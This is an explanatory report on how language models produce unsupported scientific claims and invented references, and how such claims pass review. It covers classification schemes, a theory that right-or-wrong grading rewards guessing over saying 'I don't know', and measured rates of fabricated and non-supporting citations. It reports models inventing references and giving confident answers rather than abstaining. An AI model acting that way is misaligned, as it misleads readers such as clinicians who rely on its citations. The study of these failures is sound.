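# Unsupported scientific claims in language-model output: how they arise and how they pass review

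## What counts as an unsupported scientific claim?

An unsupported scientific claim is a statement about science, medicine or regulated work (drug manufacturing, for instance) that the cited or available evidence does not adequately support. It may still be true. Such claims predate language models. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, a 2015 review, collected studies of sentences in medical papers that misreport the works they cite. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis suggesting that inaccurate citations of a single 1980 letter in a medical journal may have contributed to the American opioid epidemic. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can now produce the same kind of sentence in seconds, with a reference attached.

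*Hallucination* is the usual term for model output that is plausible but false, or that is absent from the material it is supposed to be based on. The term overlaps with "unsupported claim", but it applies only to what a model wrote, whereas an unsupported claim is any claim that its evidence does not support, whoever wrote it.

### How a model writes, and what retrieval adds

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Suppose a model is writing this sentence about an invented drug: "In adults with reduced kidney function, lower the dose of tamoravine to 50 mg a day (Harlow and colleagues, 2019)." After "lower the dose of tamoravine to", a number is likely, and then a unit. The model produces the reference in the same way, because a surname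 and a year are likely to appear in brackets at the end of a medical sentence, and no step in the procedure looks up the reference.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe three stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, becoming what they call a completion machine. Developers then train it on pairs of instructions and good responses, and finally adjust it towards the answers that people prefer. None of these stages, as they describe them, records which document a statement came from.

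Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard way to try to supply the missing document. The system searches a collection or the web and places the passages it finds in the model's input. The model then writes an answer and marks each sentence with the number of a passage. Deep research agents do the same for long reports, running many searches on their own before writing. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) calls the marker "a promise about provenance". The marker is useful because it gives readers a source to open and read, but the model still predicts both the marker and the words of the answer.

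Khan and Bhuyan show that a model's citation can be only loosely connected to its answer. They gave a model five retrieved passages and asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added four words from that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still among the five passages. The model was a small one from 2024, so the case shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens in the strongest current systems.

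*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties of citations. A citation is *correct* if the document supports the sentence, and *faithful* if the model relied on that document when writing the sentence. A model can write an answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to support it, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful. For a pharmacist checking a dose, correctness matters most, and it is the only one of the two properties she can check by reading. "Support" here always means correctness in this sense.

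### When a source supports a claim

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest test. A source P supports a sentence s if an ordinary reader would agree, with the level of confidence the task demands, that "According to P, s".

A sentence has to make sense on its own before anyone can apply the test. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until someone specifies that "he" is George Harrison and that the moment is the release of his album *Wonderwall Music*. An encyclopedia paragraph that gives his birth as February 1943 and the release as November 1968 then supports the sentence, even though the number 25 doesn't appear in it, because the test allows subtraction. The test also fixes a time for the sentence, which matters a great deal in medicine because "the recommended dose is 50 mg" is a different claim in 2026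 than in 2019.

Support also comes in degrees. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a study of automated citation checking, labels a claim "partially supported" if it has some basis in the cited paper but goes beyond it, for example by generalising too far or overstating the strength of the result.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude the source's accuracy from their test and leave source quality to separate measures. The statement "according to this paper, the dose is 50 mg" therefore passes if the paper gives that dose, even if the journal has retracted the paper for faked data.

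An accurate report of a mistaken paper is therefore supported but false. A claim can also be true but unsupported, as early research on automatic summaries showed. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had models summarise news articles in one sentence. One summary correctly placed a London mayoral election in 2016, although the article did not give the year. They called such additions *factual hallucinations* and were willing to accept them where they improved the summary, though over 90% of the outside material in their sample was wrong. That position is reasonable for a news digest but much harder to defend for a treatment protocol, where the reader cannot tell which additions are correct.

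Suppose a language model states that the right dose of tamoravine is 50 mg and cites a paper that Harlow and colleagues never wrote. Even if the dose is right, the claim is unsupported. If good evidence exists elsewhere, citing it would fix the problem, but nobody knows that this is possible until someone finds the real source. Until then, a pharmacist who follows the reference finds nothing, just as she would if the dose were wrong.

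### Earlier classifications

Maynez and colleagues sorted hallucinations by where the unsupported material came from, and later work made their two categories standard terms. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, and an *extrinsic* one adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of an article reporting that American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If a summary dates the approval to 2021, the error is intrinsic. If it mentions a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine trial that isn't in the article, the addition is extrinsic and may well be true.

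These two categories are enough as long as the source is sound. If Harlow's paper exists but its journal has withdrawn it, a model that summarises it accurately commits neither kind of hallucination.

These terms are hard to apply to chatbots, because often there is no source document. Huang and colleagues replaced them with *factuality* and *faithfulness* hallucination. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied text or the answer's own logic, as when a model places the source of the Nile in "mountain ranges" although the supplied passage has it in the Great Lakes region. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that this split confuses where an error came from with the standard for judging it.

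Outdated information is hard to classify. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data stop in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo. The correct answer is Paris, but the paper does not count Tokyo as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. It reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treats factual correctness as a separate problem. This distinction is sensible for model developers because the two problems have different remedies. It does not help a nurse who is given an outdated dose from a guideline that has since been replaced, because that answer would not count as a hallucination.

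Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to cover all of this with one definition. They argue that every test of hallucination assumes a reference "world" that determines what is true, a view of that world available to the model, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. Suppose a model is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, answers that he is fictional and has no address. Whether this is a hallucination depends on whether the passage or the real world takes precedence. The best part of the proposal is that it makes people state this policy. But the definition has a gap that matters for science. It allows a claim to be true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination. A confident claim about a question that research has not settled is classed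 as unknown, so it does not count as a hallucination unless one reads it as also making a claim about the state of the evidence.

At the other extreme, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count any misleading medical content from a model as a hallucination. This covers everything a doctor would worry about, but a reviewer can't tell from the definition alone what to look up.

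The labelling scheme closest to scientific writing is SciHal, which Li, Palfi and colleagues built at the publisher Elsevier and describe in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (2025). They used Scopus AI, Elsevier's RAG research assistant, which searches millions of abstracts. They took 488 questions based on those of real users and split the answers into 4,592 claims. Subject experts then compared each claim with the abstracts retrieved for it, up to 20 per answer, using a two-tier set of labels. About two thirds of the claims contained errors planted with a language model so that every type would be present. The mix of labels therefore differs from what a user would see.

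| Coarse label | Fine label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | At least one passage clearly supports the claim and none contradicts it |
| Unverifiable | Unrelated | Claim and abstracts concern different topics |
| Unverifiable | Related | Same topic, but the abstracts do not cover the specific point |
| Contradiction | Entity error | Wrong person, place, organisation or product |
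| Contradiction | Numeric error | Wrong number, such as 90% for 80% |
| Contradiction | Opposite meaning | The claim reverses the finding |
| Contradiction | Missing information | The claim drops a condition or other critical part |
| Contradiction | Misinterpretation | Overstatement, faulty logic, or a consensus implied where the references disagree |

SciHal makes distinctions that the older pairs do not. For example, if an abstract reports that exercise helps when people do it consistently and eat well, and the claim mentions only the exercise, SciHal has a label for that omission. The experts judged claims only against abstracts that the system had retrieved, so the scheme has no label for an invented reference, and a claim copied faithfully from a retracted abstract counts as entailment. The scheme also has no label for disagreement between sources.

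Omissions were also very hard to label, even for specialists with the abstracts in front of them. On the harder half of the claims, where the first expert's label differed from an automated judge's, a second expert labelled 79 as missing information, but the first had given that label to only 4 of them.

Research on citations uses different categories. *CiteAudit* (2026) tests only whether the cited work exists. It counts a reference as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential details (title, authors, identifier or address, venue, year). *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a more detailed classification, which ranges from total fabrication to real works with some details corrupted.

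Other researchers assume the cited work exists and study whether it supports the claim. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort miscitations, meaning citations of real works that do not support the sentence, into nine types, and they found published examples of every type except "other". In one example, a paper justified holding three focus groups by calling that number "recommended in recently published studies". The cited work had surveyed 220 papers, found that the number of groups ranged from 1 to 96, and made no recommendation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues classify this error as "over-specific", which seems an awkward fit for presenting a count of what studies did as advice. It is still an excellent example, because the reference is real and on the right topic, so only someone who reads it will notice the error.

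### Six places where the link can break

From here on, this report uses its own classification, which doesn't come from any of these works. Nobody has tested whether independent readers would apply it the same way. It sorts claims by where the link to the evidence breaks, because that determines who can notice the break and what they need to check. The tamoravine sentence can fail at each of the six points.

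**The cited source does not exist.** Harlow and colleagues published nothing on tamoravine in 2019. The dose may be right or wrong, but the reference is not evidence either way.

**The source does not support the claim.** The paper is real, but Harlow only recorded what doctors were prescribing. Many of them gave 50 mg, but the paper does not recommend a dose.

**Retracted source.** Harlow did recommend 50 mg, in those words, but the journal withdrew the article in 2022, three years after publication, because the data were unreliable. Comparing the sentence with the paper won't reveal the problem, which is recorded in the retraction notice. Models do not reliably catch it either. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that ChatGPT usually endorsed, at least in part, claims that researchers had taken from retracted articles.

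A claim can be unsupported because its source is outdated or because other sources conflict with it. For example, a sentence may take a drug's dose from a paper that has not been withdrawn, although the manufacturer has since revised the label to 25 mg. Or two national regulators may currently give different doses, and the sentence presents one as the only answer.

**Insufficient evidence.** The paper is current and has not been retracted, and it does propose 50 mg, but it is based on eleven patients and no comparison group. That is not enough evidence to support an instruction to lower the dose. It would have been better to abstain by stating that the evidence does not settle the question.

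**Missing requirement.** In this case, the evidence is excellent and 50 mg is correct, but the text omits the label's requirement for a new kidney test after one week. The claim "According to the label, the dose is 50 mg" is still clearly supported.

A sentence that drops a limit stated in its source is a miscitation. For example, if the label gives 50 mg only for patients who are not on dialysis, and the sentence omits that limit, it covers more people than the label does. The last class, missing requirements, is for text that is correct as written but lacks something that a source, a law or a protocol requires. A sentence can fail in more than one way, so it is convenient to check for problems in the order above, since there is no point in weighing the evidence in a paper that does not exist.

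| Where the link breaks | Example | Who could notice | What they would have to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such source | Scientific: a title and identifier in a reference list match no published work | Any author, editor or reader with access to a catalogue | The title and the identifier, and whether both lead to the same work |
| The source does not support the claim | Scientific: "three focus groups, the recommended number", citing a survey that only counted groups | Someone who opens the cited work, ideally a specialist | The relevant passage in the full text |
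| Retracted source | Clinical: a treatment summary rests on a trial that its journal has withdrawn | Anyone who checks the article's status; an old saved copy gives no sign | The journal's current page for the article, or a database of retractions |
| Conflicting or outdated sources | Regulatory: a factory instruction follows version 3 of a procedure when version 4 is in force | Whoever maintains the documents, or a practitioner who knows the current rule | Version numbers and dates, rival documents, and the rule for which one prevails |
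| Insufficient evidence | Clinical: "prevents relapse", from one small study without a control group | A statistician or a specialist in the field | The study's design and size, and other studies of the same question |
| Missing requirement | Regulatory: a trial protocol has correct doses but no rule for stopping the trial | Someone who knows what the document must contain | The governing regulation or checklist, read against the whole document |

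Checking gets harder further down the table, though not at an even rate. A clerk can find an invented reference in a minute. But a reader can find a missing requirement only by starting from the rule, because the text contains no sentence to question.

### A wrong claim and a missing review

All six classes describe faults in a text. Whether anyone checked the text depends on the people and procedures around it, and either the text or the review can be faulty without the other. If a hospital pharmacist looks up tamoravine, finds that the dose should be 25 mg and deletes the sentence, the claim was wrong but the review worked. If a correct dose enters the hospital's protocol unchecked, the review has failed even though the text is right, and the next unchecked sentence may be wrong. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, similarly treats weak gatekeeping as a layer of risk distinct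 from the training data and the training process.

A reviewer can also look for the wrong fault. An editor who confirms only that every reference exists has ruled out the fault in the first row of the table but none of the others, even though the file will list the references as checked.

Writing a wrong claim and approving it also call for different remedies. A better model writes fewer wrong claims, but people still have to set up a review gate, a point that a document may not pass until someone has done a specified check, and appoint an owner, the named person who answers for the claim being correct. When a false dose reaches a patient, "the model hallucinated" explains how the sentence was written, but someone still has to find out how it was approved.

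## Why do models invent references and findings?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms. DeepSeek gave a different title and dated the degree to Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. Kalai had finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. None of the chatbots searched the web, and none gave the right title or year.

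The best-developed explanation of why models invent references and findings comes from a paper written mostly by researchers at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised and extended it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pre-training pushes a model to produce some false statements even if every sentence it learns from is true. Developers could train models out of this afterwards, but they mostly judge models by tests on which a guess never scores worse than no answer.

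### Writing true sentences and recognising them

The argument about pre-training compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true sentences from the training text with an equal share of false ones, picked at random from all the plausible false sentences, and the task is to sort the mixture. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every sentence. Let V be the set of valid sentences, E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| their sizes. The sorter accepts a sentence if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

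share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of the mixture sorted wrongly − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures calibration by comparing the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold with the share of the training text that does. Pre-training should make δ small, because a large δ means that scaling all the accepted probabilities up or down would fit the text better, so training could still improve the model.

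The proof considers the two mistakes a sorter can make. The first is accepting a false sentence. Each false sentence makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the model writes an accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|, so it is at least twice as common in the output as in the mixture. The second is rejecting a true sentence because the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. True sentences below the threshold can account for little of that total, since each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to false ones.

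A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and a model that must name a date spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the mixture wrong. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

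A good model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns that help it tell correct spellings from incorrect ones, but birthdays follow no such patterns. A model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting training sentences word for word, but it would then predict text in general poorly, and pre-training rewards good prediction.

### Facts that appear only once

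Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts there are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items in a sample that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. By this estimate, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a capital city wrong, because the text repeats those many times.

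The rule is approximate because the theorem also subtracts 2/|E|, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ, where N is the number of training examples. For a well-calibrated model, these corrections total about one percentage point with a billion examples. With a million, they total twelve points and lower the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to under 8%. The rule therefore applies to very large collections of facts.

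The rule also needs strong assumptions: each question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of every other answer, there is only one way to write that answer, and the training text contains no falsehoods. (The authors expect more errors if it does.) In much of science, answers aren't independent. A pharmacologist, for example, can often guess a drug's dose from those of related drugs. The rule therefore fits arbitrary details better than findings. *Innovation* (2026) points out another limit in the 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala from which this work grew. That framework defines a fact solely as whatever belongs to the distribution the training text came from, so the claims of a retracted paper would count as facts.

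The prediction has held up within those limits. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that when Miao and Kearns varied how much of a simulated training set was new, hallucination rose and fell as predicted.

The bound requires details that are both arbitrary and rare. The details of a reference are arbitrary, since a model can't infer from the title of a paper on kidney dosing that it appeared in volume 41 and began on page 212. But in the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues doubt that references are rare, because researchers publicise their work and the same reference turns up on personal pages, in CVs, on preprint servers and in other papers' reference lists. They therefore expect few references to appear only once, in which case their theorem has little bearing on them. They suggest that the model represents the information badly,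 since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, and the word was in the question. Models read text as tokens rather than individual letters, and a later DeepSeek model that spelled the word out answered correctly.

This correction is reasonable, but it is inferred from how academics behave rather than from a count of how often references recur in training data. It fits famous papers better than obscure ones. A trial that few people cited may well appear with its full details only once or twice, and the original explanation could still be right for papers like that.

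Missing knowledge can't be the only reason models get things wrong. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the probabilities behind wrong answers from instruction-tuned models. In 16% to 47% of these answers, the model had put substantial probability on the correct concept but still produced something else. This was more common in larger models.

The theorem does not make invention inevitable either. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses it alongside a more pessimistic result by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can agree with a computable ground truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program would never hallucinate if it used a table of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise tells general readers that models can abstain.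 The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether "I don't know" counts as a failure.

### Why a guess pays

The theorem applies to models that have only been pre-trained. The assistants people use have been trained further, which could in principle teach them not to answer when unsure. They often answer anyway, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how tests are scored.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the examiner picks. A model that is right with probability c can expect c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero only if c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points (the 2025 preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should say "I don't know". Right-or-wrong grading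 sets t to 0, so an error loses no points and a guess can only raise the score.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, errors cost 0 | Expected score, errors cost 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 | 0 |

Nine of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers on a ten-point scale, but its rubric could still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

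They also compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer most of the questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, it would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

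When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, so one line of instructions was enough to remove its earlier caution. They then tested a simple safeguard on four of the strongest models of early 2026, in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. This cut errors in all four but also cut accuracy (for GPT-5, from 49% to 42%), which gives developers who compete on accuracy a reason to leave it out.

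None of this evidence shows how much of the invention in real use comes from grading. But grading does create an incentive to invent, and users can recreate it without noticing. For example, if someone asks for twenty references, fifteen good ones look like an incomplete answer.

### How often models invent references

In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews, each with at least 20 references, for their study *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025). The reviews covered major depression, which researchers have studied heavily, binge eating disorder, which they have studied moderately, and body dysmorphic disorder, which they have studied little. Each disorder had a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments. The team then searched Google Scholar and several other databases for all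 176 references.

| | General review: invented | Specialised review: invented | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| All | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 35 of 176 (20%) |

The disorder's familiarity strongly affected how often GPT-4o invented references. The effect of a narrower prompt was less clear. It raised the rate sharply for binge eating disorder, but the overall difference was small enough to be chance. The binge eating result makes sense because the prompt asked for 20 references when only about a dozen trials of digital treatments existed, against more than a hundred for depression. For body dysmorphic disorder, which had even fewer trials, GPT-4o gave only 17 references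 and invented a smaller share of them, but this is weak evidence because each prompt produced only one review.

Of the 141 real references, 64 had at least one wrong detail. Invented and faulty references together came to 99 of 176, or 56%, which is less than the "nearly two-thirds" in the paper's abstract.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of references in experiments from 2023 to 2025. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had two models write short student-style papers on 42 broad topics, such as Brexit and the purpose of Stonehenge. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, slightly below the range reported in the 2026 paper.

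The rate of invented references therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the task. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that the same GPT-4 invented 47% of titles when Agrawal and colleagues asked it about computer science. *ChatGPT hallucinates fake but plausible scientific citations at a staggering rate* (Dolan, 2024) reports a test of ChatGPT in which the rate ranged from 6% to 60% across subfields of psychology.

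Researchers also count different kinds of errors. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a test on the intensive care of brain injuries, GPT invented 27% of its references, including trials, meta-analyses and guideline updates. These made up 39% of its faulty references, so counting every faulty reference would have given a rate of about 70%.

Giving a model real records to work from reduces invented references the most. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) showed models 30 papers at a time and had them cite about ten. No model averaged more than 1.2% invented references, and several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced none.

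The best figures for the models of late 2026 come from law. *NitiBench+* (2026) had 33 models answer questions about Thai law from memory and checked whether the sections they cited exist. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of its 4,940 citations and Gemini 4 Argon one of its 3,692, while some small open models invented thousands. With a search tool, the strong models still invented none or almost none. Several small models rarely or never used the tool, and they invented up to 24% of their citations.

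One in five thousand is a large improvement on 2023, but we can't assume the same rate for scientific references. A law's sections are numbered in order, so even a wrong guess will often match a section that exists, whereas a guessed article title almost never matches a real article.

*Citing Less Critically* (2026) tested older models on a task closer to what a scientist would ask for. Six models had to supply 132,913 citations for passages of text. A bibliographic database contained a match for 70.5% of those from GPT-5.1 and 39.5% of those from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Another model with web search then checked 100 unmatched titles from each, and judged 28% of the GPT-5.1 titles and 73% of the Haiku titles to be complete inventions. If those samples are typical, GPT-5.1 invented around 8% of its references outright and Haiku more than 40%. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability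 and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) found that letting the model reason for longer also helps. We don't yet know how often the newest models invent scientific references when they work from memory.

### What an invented reference looks like

An invented reference usually has all the parts of a real one. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) gives examples from conference papers on language technology. One is a reference to an article called "Do large language models understand instructions?", with a 2023 date, a preprint number and well-known researchers in that field listed as authors. A few are easier to spot, such as one whose preprint number consists entirely of the letter X.

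A working DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article) doesn't show that a reference is real. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o attached DOIs to 33 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

An invented reference may list real researchers, made-up names or both. Zhao and colleagues compared references that match no known work with ordinary ones. Names in the unmatched references were 22% less likely to belong to a published researcher. Those that did belonged to people with on average 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references, so prominent scientists get credit for papers they never wrote. This is as one would expect if the model fills in the author field with likely names.

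*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found something similar by asking models who wrote real papers. For single-author papers, the models named an average of 2.5 people, of whom 2.3 were wrong. Among answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71% of the time.

Asking a model repeatedly who wrote a work can expose an invented reference. Agrawal and colleagues found that models recalled real works' authors accurately but listed different authors for an invented work from one attempt to the next. These inconsistent answers were a sign that the reference was doubtful, although nothing in the reference itself showed it.

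Language models reuse some of the names they invent. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to make up experts, with 30 prompts for each type of request. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of its answers, often with a colleague called "Marcus Chen" when the prompt asked for a pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93%. The most common names change with each release, and Vasquez was down to 6% by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the prompts asked for fictional people, these figures don't measure how often the names appear in invented references. Real people have these names too, so seeing one in a reference is only a reason to check it.

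Brzozowski and Chung also found the names in Zenodo, a research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo registers a DOI for whatever its users upload. The researchers searched it for two journal titles that are missing from Crossref, the main registry of scholarly publications, and found 1,655 records. The records list publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of their DOIs were registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the researchers had not searched for her name.

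By May 2026 the search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of these records. But their DOIs work and lead to pages with the right title and author. To discover that an article never appeared in the listed journal, a reader would have to look up the journal or notice when the DOI was registered.

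## Why do real citations fail to support the claims attached to them?

A search tool gives a model real pages to cite, but those pages often don't support the sentences that cite them. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing each sentence with the page it cites. One long report can contain a couple of hundred citations, so they mostly use language models to make the comparisons.

### Checking a report claim by claim

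The clearest description of such a test comes from staff at the accounting firm PwC. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, take a finished report and have a program split it into sentences and pair each one with its citation. If a citation appears only at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. The program then downloads the cited pages, and each pair goes through three tests:

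1. Does the link work? The pair fails if the page is missing, blocked or too slow to load.
2. Is the page on the same topic as the sentence? A model judge (a language model that decides whether a source fits a claim) compares the sentence with the first 5,000 characters of the page.
3. Does the page support the sentence? A model judge looks in the page for the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. The pair passes if the page supports them or is consistent with them. It fails if the page contradicts them or doesn't mention them, or if the judge is uncertain.

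Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted an error in an example in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, a follow-up from the same office. A report describes the Taylor series, a way of approximating a function near a point, as a finite sum of terms, and cites an online calculus textbook. The link leads to a real book that covers Taylor series, so the citation passes the first two tests. It fails the third because the book defines the series as an infinite sum. A reader who clicked the link and saw a page about Taylor series might well have checked no further.

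Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on questions from a pool of 130. These are eight of them:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
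| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A working link is weak evidence that a source supports the claim it's attached to. GPT-5.4 had one dead link in 2,159 checks, yet fewer than half of its citations supported their sentences. Newer models aren't necessarily better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below its predecessor. Onweller and colleagues suggest that citing more lowers a model's accuracy. That fits the difference between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's, but the Claude models alone range from 52% to 77%, so it can't be the full explanation.

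The newest models here date from early 2026, and there seems to be no published test of this kind on later ones.

### Does more searching make it worse?

In a second experiment in *Cited but Not Verified*, the team varied how many tool calls (mostly searches and page visits) two of the models could make. The table gives the share of citations that passed the support test.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
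|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. (The "42%" in the paper's abstract is the average of these two falls, in percentage points.) Links kept working and pages stayed on topic at every depth. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model given many pages mixes up which fact came from which.

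That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. An answer written after two searches probably makes fewer and simpler claims than a report written after 150, so the claims themselves may get harder to support. GPT-5.4's decline is also uneven. It lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, fewer than 10 between 10 and 100, and about 20 more at the end. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each figure, and some of those counts may be tiny, since 78.6% could be 11 out of 14 and 80% could be four out of five.

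The main test may also be smaller than it looks. The share of questions for which a model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%. No whole number out of 130 gives those percentages, so each model probably answered 30 questions.

Several of the scoring rules lower measured support. The judge fails citations it can't confirm, so the failures include some good ones. The end-of-passage rule can attach a citation to sentences that the model didn't use it to support. The paper mentions the 5,000-character cutoff only for the topic test, but if the support judge saw the same excerpt, it missed anything after perhaps the first 800 words. Accepting pages that are only "consistent" with a claim raises measured support.

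The judge's own accuracy is also uncertain. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand but don't report how often they agreed with it. Leung and colleagues later tested eight model judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with planted errors. A person had reviewed every label. The judges' F1 scores for support were between 0.65 and 0.75. F1 combines the share of a judge's approvals that are right with the share of good citations that it approves. A judge that scores 0.75 might, for instance, be wrong about a quarter of what it approves and also reject a quarter of the good citations. The differences between the eight judges could be due to chance. Only 18% of the citations in this set were good, which makes a high F1 harder to reach, so the scores don't transfer directly to ordinary reports.

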